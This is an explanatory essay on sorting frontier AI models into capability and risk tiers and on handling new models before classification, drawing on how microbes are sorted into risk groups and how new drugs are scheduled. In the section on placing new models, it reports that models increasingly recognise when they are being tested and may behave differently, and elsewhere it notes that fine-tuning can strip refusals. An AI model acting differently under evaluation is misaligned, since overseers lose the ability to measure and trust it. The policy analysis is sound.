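# Sorting frontier AI models into capability tiers, and treating new models before they are classified

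## What capability tiers are and why new models are hard to place

A capability tier is one of a few ordered classes into which a company, a regulator or an expert body sorts AI models by what they can do, with fixed precautions for each class. The practice is much older than AI. Microbiologists group microbes by how dangerous they are to handle, governments sort drugs into schedules, and nuclear regulators sort radioactive sources into categories. When people agree on the classes beforehand, they don't have to debate the precautions from scratch for each new microbe or drug. They still have to decide how to handle a new item until it is classified. That interval matters a good deal for AI because the most capable models are usually the newest.

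The question became practical in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order directing US agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. By the end of November, Congress had before it a bill that would make such reviews compulsory, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Both plans need a rule for models that nobody has yet checked.

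### The five parts of a tier system

A tier system consists of the tiers, the criteria that separate them, a body with the authority to apply those criteria, the precautions for each tier, and a default rule for models that have no tier yet.

A woodworking club sorts the machines in its shared workshop into green, amber and red tiers to prevent blade injuries. The criteria are whether a machine has a powered blade and how quickly that blade stops. A green machine has no powered blade, an amber machine has one that stops within a second of the user letting go, and a red machine has one that runs for longer. The one-second limit is a threshold, the point at which a machine moves up a tier. The classifying body is a committee that meets on the first Monday of the month. Each tier has its own precautions. Any member may use a green machine, an amber machine requires a one-hour class, and a red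 machine requires a supervisor in the room.

Then somebody donates an old bandsaw ten days before the committee meets, and nobody has timed the blade. The club has four options until the committee decides. It can treat the saw as green, which lets anyone use it and puts members at risk of injury if it turns out to be dangerous. It can treat the saw as red, which limits members' use of a machine that may turn out to be amber but gives the donor a good reason to time the blade. It can lock the saw away. Or the workshop steward can inspect it that evening and call it amber for now, subject to the committee's decision, which is a provisional classification. A club that has never considered the question has a permissive default, since nothing in its rules stops anyone from switching the saw on.

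How often the default rule applies depends on how the club writes its criteria. If the club listed red-tier machines by name ("table saw, radial-arm saw, lathe"), the bandsaw would fall outside the system until someone amended the list. The club instead classifies by criteria, so a tier includes any machine that fits its description. The bandsaw is therefore amber or red as soon as it arrives, though someone still has to time the blade to find out which.

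### Models, weights and tests

A frontier AI model is a very large mathematical function. A computer turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The fixed numbers it multiplies by are the model's weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the files to themselves and let customers send in questions (a closed-weight model), while others publish the files (an open-weight model).

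Training sets a model's weights. A program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts every weight to make the correct prediction slightly more likely. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). As a rule of thumb, the usual designs of language model need six operations per weight per fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of training text needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. A developer can therefore estimate training compute before training begins.

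This long first phase is called pretraining. Fine-tuning follows it and trains the model further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions or refuse certain requests. Someone else who has the weights can use it to remove the refusals.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. It can change what the model gets done without changing the weights. For example, a model might find a flaw in a given program on 5 per cent of its attempts. If a harness lets it make fifty independent attempts and check each answer by running the program, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent.

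An evaluation is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo that grew out of an expert meeting at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes two kinds. One tests general skills such as mathematics, in the hope that they also indicate ability in dangerous fields. The other measures the danger more directly, for instance by testing whether people get further towards making a dangerous biological agent with the model's help than with an internet search alone. Both kinds of result depend on elicitation, which is the effort testers put into getting the model to perform at its best.

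### Hazard, capability and risk

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a bandsaw blade. Risk is the expected harm from a hazard. If accident *i* has probability *pᵢ* over a year and does harm *hᵢ*, the risk for the year is the sum of *pᵢ* × *hᵢ* over all possible accidents. A guard over the blade lowers the risk without removing the hazard.

A capability is something a model can do when a tester tries hard to make it, leaving aside its safeguards and who will use it. Some capabilities are hazards, such as finding unknown flaws in a waterworks' software, but most, such as writing a sonnet, are not.

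People who write about AI policy often use these words interchangeably. The American proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies set "hazard levels" but promises stronger protection for "riskier" models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies, reproduces Microsoft's levels for weapons-related ability, the lowest of which includes a model that doesn't respond to questions about such attacks. A model that knows the answers but refuses to give them can therefore get the same level as a model that knows nothing, even though the first could help with an attack if someone removed the refusal.

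A hypothetical model shows how far apart capability and risk tiers can be. Testers find that, with its safeguards switched off, the model can guide an unskilled person through breaking into a mid-sized company's network. That puts it in tier 3 of a regulator's four-tier capability scale. The regulator also has a risk scale with a threshold at $1 million of expected loss a year. Suppose 200 people a year seriously try to misuse the model, one in fifty of those it helps succeeds, and each break-in costs $10 million.

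| How people reach the model | People it helps in a year | Expected break-ins | Expected loss | Capability tier | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the developer, behind filters that stop 99 in 100 | 2 | 0.04 | $0.4 million | 3 | Lower |
| Same filters, after someone publishes a trick that gets 1 in 5 past them | 40 | 0.8 | $8 million | 3 | Higher |
| From published weights, with the safeguards stripped out | 200 | 4 | $40 million | 3 | Higher |

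The weights encode the same abilities in all three rows, but the expected loss varies a hundredfold. The middle row matches a case raised by Caputo and colleagues, who want companies and regulators to reassess released models when circumstances change, such as when a new technique for getting around safeguards or a new, skilled group of attackers appears. The bottom row troubles Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who contributed to the memo. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), he explains that a developer who controls all access to a model can combine protections in the model, filters around it and monitoring of users, whereas open-weight models are hard to safeguard. He expects a large AI-enabled terrorist attack, if one comes, to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one.

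### What risk tiers are for

Caputo and colleagues define risk tiers as "categories based on expected harm" that fix in advance which measures apply to systems at each level. They want tiers mainly because writing them down makes a company think about what could go wrong, and commit to a response, before it has a finished product to sell. Published tiers also let outsiders see how much risk a company is accepting on their behalf. If several companies used the same tiers, a government could begin to add up the risks, which matters because the public bears the risk from all of the companies at once.

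The memo sketches four tiers, from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", and a grid of likelihood against severity. An 85 per cent chance of a trivial harm and a 1 per cent chance of a serious one might both pass, while a 95 per cent chance of the trivial harm and a 5 per cent chance of the serious one might both fail. Where to draw the lines depends on how much risk a society will accept. Caputo and colleagues regard that as a political question, which governments have left to the companies by not regulating. The companies' chiefs have since moved some way towards giving up that decision. *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, a TechCentral article, describes a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a testing body funded by the industry and backed by Washington, alongside Amodei's call for a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models. Both men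 want a body to check models, but they disagree about who should sit on it.

Caputo and colleagues recommend that companies set tiers by estimating the likelihood and severity of harm in numbers where they can. Where they can't, companies should define tiers by scenario, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions of it lower down. Companies should rely on capability alone only if neither method works. Caputo and colleagues put capability last because tests can miss a model whose abilities are "jagged", strong in one narrow area and weak around it, and because the scores don't measure how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

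For a new model, though, there is a good case for starting with a capability tier instead of a risk tier. Every figure in the table above except the capability tier depends on information about users, filters and victims. A model that has just finished training has no users, and its developer may not have decided how to release it. Anyone who gives it a risk tier at that point has to guess most of the inputs, while a capability tier requires only the model and some tests. Caputo and colleagues themselves expect capability tests to remain the baseline, with estimates of the surrounding risk added where possible.

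The better safeguards hold, the more the choice between the two scales matters. If attackers can remove safeguards, as Caputo and colleagues believed in June 2025, a very capable model may belong in the top risk tier whatever its developer does, and the two scales measure nearly the same thing. Casper was more hopeful in the autumn of 2026, at least about closed models. He wrote that a developer using all the available safeguards can make a model "not perfectly secure, but very secure" against the usual kinds of misuse. For open-weight models, Caputo and colleagues' judgment still looks right.

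Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to match precautions to tiers. A company could have a risk budget and choose the cheapest measures that keep expected harm within it, or a regulator could prescribe measures for each tier regardless of cost. The budget is more flexible, but a company can't apply it to a risk it hasn't measured, so prescribed measures have an obvious advantage for a brand-new model. The memo gives guarding the weights against theft as an example of a measure that may be worth requiring at any price.

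### Why a new model is hard to place

The bandsaw was easy to classify because it didn't change while the committee was deciding, a stopwatch was the only instrument needed, and there was only one bandsaw. None of these conditions holds for AI models.

**A new model can be stolen or used before anyone has measured its capabilities**, because its weights are stored on disk from the first day of training. Caputo and colleagues therefore propose assigning a preliminary tier before pretraining begins, based on a forecast from the planned compute, data and design. They think such forecasts are reasonable for most large models, but weaker for models that specialise in a field such as biology and for the newer "reasoning" models, which gain ability by computing for longer on each question. Some developers' own tiers also apply before a model is finished. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness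 Framework* (2025), a system at Critical, the higher of two levels, needs safeguards while it is still in development. This depends on tests that can detect when a system has reached that level, and those tests are becoming harder to trust. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, an expert survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is studying them, as Transformer noted in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A low score may therefore mean that the model can't do the task, or that it behaved differently because it was being tested.

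**Capability has no natural unit.** Radioactivity can be measured in becquerels, the number of atoms that decay each second, and different instruments will give much the same number. For AI models, training compute is easy to count, but it measures only the resources used to build the model. Test scores measure capability more directly, but they vary with the harness and the elicitation, so a score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, and nobody knows how far the ability exceeds it. Verbal descriptions, such as "gives a novice meaningful help", are closest to what people fear but leave the most room for argument. Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI, according to the policies that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety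 Policies* reproduces.

Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers to deal with the measurement problem, so that a model scoring just below a threshold goes into the tier above. The buffer should match the test's likely error and grow in the higher tiers, where mistakes are more serious. This is sensible, but setting the buffer's size requires at least a rough estimate of the error, which is hardest to get for a model unlike any before it.

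**One model can become many.** Copying a model's weights exactly takes no more skill than copying any other large file. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune it, merge it with another model, compress it to run on cheaper machines, or train a second model to imitate its answers. The resulting derivative may be weaker than the original, stronger in one respect, or the same except that its refusals are gone. If a tier applies only to a particular set of weights, a trivial change produces an unclassified model. But if every derivative automatically inherits the tier, a small and harmless imitation is subject to the full precautions of the original. MeriTalk reports that the bill before Congress would require a fresh review after "substantial modifications", so much will depend on how "substantial" is interpreted.

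A model can also outgrow its tier without any change to its weights, since a better harness may appear a year after release. Retesting every old model each time would take a lot of work. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping models that had similar compute and data, and testing one from each group with the new techniques, but they note that nobody has yet established whether models in such a group respond alike.

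## Pathogens: how microbes are sorted into risk groups

Microbiologists sort microbes into four tiers called risk groups, or hazard groups in Britain. Microbes in group 1 are unlikely to make anyone ill, while group 4 includes the Ebola and smallpox viruses. Laboratories use the groups to decide how carefully to handle a microbe. European law has default rules for unclassified microbes.

### The four groups

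The main criteria are how severe a disease the microbe causes, how easily it spreads outside the workplace, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2000/54/EC* (2000), a law to protect people who may be exposed to dangerous microbes at work, sets these criteria for the EU. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses nearly the same wording in *The Approved List of biological agents* (2026).

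The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has its own risk group definitions for institutions it funds to work with recombined or synthetic genetic material. NIH (2024) defines the groups only by how severe the disease is and whether it can be treated. Laboratories consider how easily the microbe spreads when they choose their precautions.

| Group | EU definition | NIH definition | Examples from the EU list |
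|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely to cause human disease | Not associated with disease in healthy adults | None, since the list starts at group 2 |
| 2 | Can cause disease; unlikely to spread to the community; usually preventable or treatable | Disease is rarely serious; often preventable or treatable | Measles virus, the tetanus bacterium |
| 3 | Can cause severe disease; may spread to the community; usually preventable or treatable | Disease is serious or lethal; may be preventable or treatable | Yellow fever virus, the tuberculosis bacterium |
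| 4 | Causes severe disease; may present a high risk of spreading; usually no effective prevention or treatment | Disease is likely to be serious or lethal; usually no prevention or treatment | Ebola virus, smallpox virus |

The criteria don't always point to the same group. The EU list, in the directive's annexes (*Indicative List of Activities*, 2020), puts measles in group 2, although measles spreads very easily, and smallpox in group 4, although a smallpox vaccine exists. The directive has no formula for combining the criteria, so experts have to weigh them, and they don't always agree. Dengue virus is in group 3 in the EU and Britain but group 2 in the United States. Herpes B, a monkey virus that occasionally infects people, is in group 3 in the EU and group 4 in Britain.

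All three systems judge a microbe by its effect on healthy adults. Employers have to separately assess the extra risk to staff who are pregnant or have weak immune systems.

### Who decides, and how long it takes

In the EU, the European Commission drafts and adopts changes to the list. It gets technical advice from national experts and consults a committee of governments, employers and trade unions. In Britain, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens prepares the list and HSE approves it. NIH publishes a proposed change, takes public comments and then publishes the final text. This process took almost eight months, from August 2023 to April 2024, for research on gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows (NIH, 2024).

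The lists can go much longer without a revision. HSE published editions in 2000, 2004, 2013, 2021, 2023 and 2026, so a microbe discovered just after the 2004 edition could have gone unlisted for nine years. The British committee can issue an initial classification between editions, but only if it expects the microbe to belong in group 3 or 4 and several users urgently need to do research on it. The default rules cover all other unlisted microbes.

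### The default rules, step by step

Suppose a hospital laboratory in an EU country isolates an unknown virus from a patient with pneumonia. The virus isn't on the EU list, but under a note to the list, that doesn't put it in group 1. NIH (2013) has the same rule for the American list.

Under Article 18 of the directive, the member state must use the EU's definitions of groups 2, 3 and 4 to classify the virus until the EU does. Because the virus came from a human, Annex III sets group 2 as the minimum unless the member state has proof that the virus is unlikely to cause disease, and a lack of reported harm isn't enough.

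Now suppose doctors know of twelve patients, two of whom needed intensive care. The disease could be usually mild, which would suggest group 2, or usually severe, which would suggest group 3. When a microbe doesn't fit clearly into one group, Article 18 requires the highest of the possible groups, so the virus goes into group 3. If blood tests later show that thousands of people had the virus without noticing, group 3 is no longer a serious possibility and the virus can move down.

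This rule is less strict than putting every unknown microbe in group 4, and it still rewards research. But the directive doesn't set a probability below which an alternative can be ignored, so someone still has to judge which alternatives are realistic. In the first week of an outbreak, when there is no treatment and nobody knows how the virus spreads, a cautious official could argue that almost any new virus might belong in group 4.

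A microbe's risk group determines the minimum precautions. A group 3 virus requires a laboratory at containment level 3 or above. If work has to start before anyone can finish the assessment, and it might seriously endanger workers' health, Article 16 also requires at least level 3.

In Britain, anyone who wants to work with a microbe that is not yet on the Approved List must choose a provisional group from the available evidence and, if in doubt between two groups, use the higher. Once the microbe is listed, the listed group takes priority. This is quick, but the person choosing has a reason to prefer the lower group, since a level 3 laboratory costs more to build and run. AI developers who grade their own models have a similar incentive.

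The EU directive has a partial check on this. An employer who provisionally puts a new microbe in group 3 must notify the authorities at least 30 days before starting work. But an employer who has already notified them of work with group 2 microbes generally doesn't have to notify them again for another group 2 microbe. The check is therefore weakest when an employer has put a dangerous microbe in too low a group.

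### SARS-CoV-2

When the virus that causes COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, appeared, it was unclear whether the lists already covered it. The EU list had the original SARS virus in group 3 and "other Coronaviridae known to be pathogenic" in group 2. SARS-CoV-2 belongs to the same species as the original SARS virus, but it was a different virus with a different name. The American list also had a general entry for coronaviruses in group 2, with exceptions for SARS and MERS, a related disease. Read literally, the general entries put SARS-CoV-2 in group 2, along with the coronaviruses that cause common colds.

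Health agencies didn't rely on that reading. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised that laboratories could do diagnostic work at biosafety level 2 but needed level 3 to grow the virus. In May the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued interim guidance calling for level 3. NIH then told the committees that oversee research at each institution to start from risk group 3, according to its *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2*.

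Several EU countries had also begun to treat the virus as group 3 by the time the EU acted. *Commission Directive (EU) 2020/739* (2020) added it to group 3 on 3 June and gave member states until 24 November to put the change into national law. Without the rule that member states classify a microbe until the EU does, workers could have faced a virus with no legal classification for most of the year.

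A footnote to the entry, which follows the WHO's advice, lets laboratories do diagnostic work such as sequencing at containment level 2 if they don't grow the virus. Growing it requires a level 3 laboratory with air pressure below that outside, so that air leaks in and not out. The Commission wanted to ensure enough testing capacity, and HSA, the Irish workplace safety regulator, gave the same reason when Ireland adopted the footnote. Member states were free to be stricter.

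The European Trade Union Confederation wanted SARS-CoV-2 placed in group 4 instead of group 3, according to Eurofound's *Update to the biological agents directive to include SARS-CoV-2* (2020). EUROGIP's *Directive on biological agents* (2020) reports that several political groups in the European Parliament's employment committee also pressed for group 4, without success.

They had a reasonable argument. Group 3 is for microbes with a vaccine or treatment that usually works, and the Commission acknowledged that SARS-CoV-2 had neither, though it pointed to vaccines in development. If that left the choice between groups 3 and 4 unclear, Article 18 favoured group 4. But group 4 is for microbes that cause severe disease, and most people who caught SARS-CoV-2 recovered. Group 4 would also have stopped most research with the live virus, because very few laboratories in the world operate at level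 4. The Commission mentioned laboratory capacity only when explaining the footnote, but it's hard to believe that the burden of the precautions had no influence on the choice of group.

The American interim classification lasted more than four years. CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024) lowered the minimum to level 2 in December 2024, even for growing the virus, and NIH moved it to group 2. Britain moved the virus down in March 2026 from group 3, where HSE's *The Approved List of biological agents* (2021) had placed it. The EU's June 2020 list has it in group 3.

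The US government's reviewers considered the virus itself, immunity in the population, and the available vaccines and treatments. A risk group therefore depends on how well protected people are as well as on what a microbe can do. A virus can move to a lower group because people have become better protected, and a variant that got past that protection could justify moving it back up.

Britain has also changed its rule for novel coronaviruses. They now start in group 3, unless they are close genetic relatives of a known coronavirus, in which case they start in its group. A close relative of SARS-CoV-2 would therefore start in group 2. CDC is more cautious and tells American laboratories not to apply its SARS-CoV-2 guidance to other coronaviruses, even those in the same species. That seems wise, because the original SARS virus is in the same species and remains in group 3.

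### What counts as one microbe

Most entries on the lists are species, but the EU uses larger or smaller units where the danger doesn't follow species lines. All ebolaviruses share one entry. The EU leaves harmless strains of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, off its list, but puts disease-causing strains in group 2 and strains that make a particular toxin, such as O157:H7, in group 3. Florida State University's *Risk Groups and Associated Agents from the NIH Guidelines* puts certain laboratory strains in group 1. Influenza A is in group 2, except for some bird flu strains and a few historical viruses, including one from the 1918 pandemic, which are in group 3.

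**Weakened strains.** Vaccine makers often use weakened live viruses. Under the EU rules, a weakened strain may need fewer precautions than its parent, but somebody has to assess the risk first. In Britain, a laboratory that wants to move a weakened strain to a lower group must treat it as a new microbe. It must also get HSE's agreement to the risk assessment, unless HSE has published guidance for that case. NIH allows reduced precautions for some weakened strains, including those that have irreversibly lost the features that made them dangerous.

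Polio shows why "irreversibly" matters. The weakened virus in the oral vaccine can regain its ability to paralyse people as it spreads. HSE puts wild poliovirus and the dangerous descendants of vaccine strains in group 3. The original vaccine strains of types 1 and 3 are in group 2, but the original type 2 vaccine strain is in group 3. Health authorities have eradicated wild type 2 and withdrawn the type 2 vaccine strain from routine vaccination, so a laboratory escape would reach many people with no immunity to it.

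The EU and British lists leave out genetically modified microbes, although both systems regulate work with them. NIH has the most detailed method. For a modified version of one known microbe, the assessment begins with the parent's risk group. For a microbe assembled from several sources, NIH suggests first considering the highest risk group among them. Researchers should then look at how much genetic material came from each source and what it does, initially assuming that every piece will work as it did in its original host.

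A microbe made by combining pieces of others may belong in a higher risk group than any of its parents, because the pieces can be more dangerous together. NIH recommends considering stricter containment in such cases, at least until researchers know more. The same rule is useful for anything made by combining parts, including merged AI models, because the parents' tiers are evidence about the result's tier but don't settle it.

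Part of a virus can have its own classification. Canada put SARS-CoV-2 in group 3, but the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Update of the Biosafety Advisory for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2* (2024) put the virus's full-length RNA in group 2. This RNA contains the virus's complete genetic instructions but lacks the particle that carries them into cells.

### Risk groups and biosafety levels

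Risk groups classify microbes and are separate from biosafety levels, which classify laboratories. Each of the four biosafety levels, which Europeans call containment levels, combines working practices, safety equipment and building design. The AI developer Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after them. Risk groups also run from 1 to 4, though the two numbers don't always match. A level 3 laboratory is the usual starting point for a group 3 microbe, but the right level also depends on what the laboratory is doing.

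Under the NIH guidelines, for example, the containment required for HIV depends on the work. A laboratory can handle infected blood samples at level 2. If it grows research quantities of the virus or does anything that might create droplets, it stays in a level 2 facility but adds level 3 practices and equipment. Industrial volumes require a full level 3 facility. The requirements differ because a spill of concentrated virus is much more dangerous than a spill of blood.

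The biosafety level can also be higher than the risk group. NIH puts dengue in group 2 and allows laboratories to grow it at level 2, but recommends a higher level for infecting animals with it. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *ISMMS SARS-CoV-2 updated policy* (2025) kept level 3 for work with live infected animals after NIH had moved SARS-CoV-2 to group 2.

Changing a microbe's risk group doesn't automatically change the precautions a laboratory must take. At the University of California, Los Angeles, existing precautions for SARS-CoV-2 stayed in force until the biosafety committee approved a request to lower them (UCLA, 2025). A laboratory that wants fewer precautions therefore has to seek approval, and a delay mainly causes inconvenience.

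### Why the WHO moved away from fixed groups

Early editions of the WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual* organised their advice around risk groups and biosafety levels. The WHO concluded that this had led people to assume a microbe's risk group determined the laboratory's biosafety level, when the risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence. It also wanted precautions that laboratories with little money could afford and maintain. In the fourth edition, published in 2020, the WHO therefore asks each laboratory to assess the risk of each activity. All laboratories meet core requirements, riskier work needs heightened control measures, and a small amount of very dangerous work needs maximum containment.

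The SARS-CoV-2 footnote shows the advantage of this approach. Sequencing a sample and growing large amounts of virus carry very different risks, so a single level for both would either delay testing or leave the more dangerous work underprotected. A laboratory that assesses the activity can also spend its money on the risks it actually has. If its main problem is badly trained staff, an expensive ventilation system won't help much.

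But assessing each activity takes time and expertise, and two laboratories can reach different answers for the same work. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process". An inspector can check fairly quickly whether a group 3 microbe is in a level 3 laboratory. Checking whether a laboratory has judged its own risks well is much harder, and the laboratory gains from a lenient answer. Common labels are also useful for communication, and the WHO hasn't entirely given them up. Its *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* explains that one combination of core requirements and heightened control measures corresponds to biosafety level 2.

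These disadvantages are greatest for a new microbe. To assess an activity, a laboratory has to know how the microbe spreads and how much of it causes an infection, and nobody knows either at first. A fixed group gives laboratories a minimum to work from while they find out. The EU directive and the NIH guidelines start with the group and then consider the activity. This suits a new microbe better than assessing the activity alone, as long as laboratories need someone else's approval to go below the minimum.

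## Drugs: how new substances are placed under control

Drug tiers, which most countries call schedules and Britain calls classes, set the rules on who may make, sell or possess each drug. Drug-control law generally doesn't apply to a new molecule until someone adds it to a schedule, which is the opposite of Europe's default for a new microbe. Clandestine chemists exploit this by altering a banned drug just enough to make an unlisted one.

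### The two drug treaties

Two UN treaties set minimum controls for the countries that have joined them. The *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (United Nations, 1975) covers cannabis, cocaine and opioids such as heroin. The *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (Centre for International Law, 1971) covers other mind-altering drugs, including LSD and amphetamines. Under both, the WHO assesses a drug and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body with 53 member countries, decides whether to schedule it.

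The schedule numbers mean different things in the two treaties. In the 1971 treaty, Schedule I is the strictest and Schedule IV the lightest. In the 1961 treaty, Schedule I has the standard controls, Schedule II has slightly lighter ones, and Schedule III is for low-risk preparations such as some codeine medicines. Schedule IV is an extra list of the Schedule I drugs that the Commission considers especially dangerous.

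| | 1961 treaty | 1971 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Test for adding a drug | Similar abuse and ill effects to a drug in Schedule I or II, or convertible into one | Dependence plus effects on the brain, or similar abuse and ill effects to a listed drug; also evidence of actual or likely abuse serious enough to justify international control |
| Controls while a decision is pending | Countries must consider Schedule I controls, and the Commission can order them | Countries must consider Schedule I or II controls if the evidence points to either |
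| Votes needed | A simple majority of members present and voting | Two-thirds of all members |
| Start of controls | When a country receives the decision | 180 days after the UN sends out the decision |

The 1961 test mostly compares a new drug with drugs already on the list. A new opioid can meet it by acting like a listed one, even if few people have taken it. The 1971 test also requires evidence about how people use the drug, or probably will, and how much harm results. It is therefore closer to a test for a risk tier, and harder to apply to a new drug.

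The 1961 treaty also has the stronger rule on provisional controls. Once a country or the WHO has notified the UN about a drug, the Commission can order every member of the treaty to apply Schedule I controls while the WHO is still assessing it. Under the 1971 treaty, countries only have to consider provisional controls. Both rules apply only to drugs that have been reported.

### One opioid, from first report to control

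Isotonitazepyne (N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene) is a nitazene, one of a family of synthetic opioids. Researchers at a Swiss chemical company first made nitazenes in the 1950s as possible painkillers, but none became an approved medicine. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime dates the first report of isotonitazepyne to 2023 (*CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force*, 2026).

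A country or the WHO can start the process by notifying the UN Secretary-General and sending its evidence, which the Secretary-General passes on to the other countries and the Commission. For isotonitazepyne, the WHO's reviewers had information that clandestine laboratories were making the drug and that it had no recognised medical use.

**Review.** The WHO Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a panel of independent scientists, reviewed isotonitazepyne at its meeting on 20–22 October 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration's *International Drug Scheduling; Convention on Psychotropic Substances; Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2026) reproduces the committee's findings. Nobody had published a controlled study of whether the drug causes dependence, in animals or in people. The committee inferred that it would, because it fully activates the same brain receptor as morphine and fentanyl.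 In animals it was more potent than either, and a drug that blocks opioids also blocked its effects. Its structure closely resembles that of another nitazene already in Schedule I. In some deaths, laboratories found isotonitazepyne and no other drug.

The committee recommended control under Schedule I of the 1961 treaty, and the WHO reported on the meeting to the Commission on 5 December. Before the vote, the FDA gave the American public six days to comment.

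In March 2026 the Commission approved the recommendation by 48 votes to none, with Qatar abstaining, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). The Secretary-General sent the decision to governments on 29 May, and the controls took effect that day.

The formal process took about seven months from the committee's meeting, but the drug had been in circulation for at least two years by then. UNODC had reports of it from 11 countries, including three deaths and one hospital case, which is little direct evidence for a worldwide control. The decision relied mainly on comparing the drug with known opioids. That comparison was sound, since the animal tests and the deaths both supported it.

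The process can be much slower. At the same session the Commission scheduled MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic drug that imitates cannabis, which countries first reported in 2015. It falls under the 1971 treaty, so the controls don't begin until 25 November 2026, 11 years after the first report. Even then, a country can give notice that it can't apply all of the controls because of exceptional circumstances, but it must still apply a minimum set, including licences for manufacture and trade.

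### National stopgaps

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) acted before the UN, putting isotonitazepyne in the top US schedule on 15 October 2025, five days before the WHO's committee met.

The ordinary American procedure is slow because it requires a full scientific evaluation. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024), the Attorney General must consider eight factors, including the drug's potential for abuse, its effects on the body and the risk to public health. The health secretary's advice on scientific and medical matters is binding, and if the secretary recommends against controlling a drug, the Attorney General can't control it.

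Section 811(h) of the code provides a faster route for an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General, who has delegated this power to the DEA, needs to consider only three of the eight factors: the history of abuse, its extent, and the risk to public health. The health secretary can comment but has no veto. The DEA must publish a notice at least 30 days before issuing the order, and the drug must go into Schedule I, whatever tier a full evaluation might put it in. An order lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by up to a year if the ordinary procedure is under way. Before Congress lengthened these limits in 2012, an order lasted one year, with a possible extension of six months, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile.

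The DEA notified the health department about isotonitazepyne and six other nitazenes on 15 April 2025. The department replied in May that it had no objection and that nobody had permission to market the drugs or test them in patients. The DEA published its notice on 26 June and issued the order 111 days later, according to its *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2025). The emergency procedure took six months. By then, American forensic laboratories had reported isotonitazepyne 12 times, from nine states.

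A UN decision can make a temporary American control permanent. When a treaty requires the United States to control a drug, the Attorney General must do so, even without the usual findings or the health secretary's evaluation. The DEA has kept several earlier nitazenes in Schedule I on this basis.

Britain's equivalent is the temporary class drug order, which Parliament created in 2011. The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for drug law, can issue one if people are misusing a drug, or probably will, and the misuse could cause harm. The minister must first consult, or receive a recommendation from, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, an expert body. An order lasts up to 12 months, but lapses after 40 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. While an order is in force, making or supplying the drug is a crime. Possessing it for personal use isn't, but the police can confiscate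 it. The first order, in April 2012, covered methoxetamine, a relative of the anaesthetic ketamine. The government permanently classified methoxetamine as a Class B drug the following February.

The British order is better suited to cases where the evidence is weak. It stops most sales while experts investigate, and a user doesn't get a criminal record for possessing something that may turn out to be fairly harmless. An American temporary order exposes users to the penalties for Schedule I possession from the first day.

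Britain also changed its default in 2016, when the Psychoactive Substances Act made it a crime to supply almost any substance for its effect on the mind, whether or not a list names it. So a seller can no longer stay within the law just by changing the molecule. Parliament exempted alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, ordinary food and medicines. The act leaves possession legal outside prisons, so the temporary orders and permanent classes still have a purpose, which is to allow heavier penalties for drugs that someone has assessed.

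### What counts as one drug

Drug laws have to specify how far a molecule can change before it becomes a different drug, much as AI rules have to specify which small changes make a new model. Controlling only one named molecule would be easy to evade, so the DEA's nitazene order also covers each drug's salts, isomers, esters and ethers. A salt is the drug combined with an acid, such as cocaine hydrochloride, the usual powder form of cocaine. An isomer has the same atoms in a different arrangement. Esters and ethers have an extra group of atoms attached through oxygen.

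An isomer can be a distinct drug with its own name, which makes it hard for people to know what the law covers. A U.S. Supreme Court file (2018) concerns a man named Kelly, who was convicted over 446 grams of ethylone, a stimulant. The DEA had named butylone in a temporary order, but not its isomer ethylone. Kelly argued that the order gave him no fair notice and that the DEA had no power to schedule unnamed isomers temporarily. The appeals court upheld his conviction. Few people other than chemists could have worked out ethylone's status from the order.

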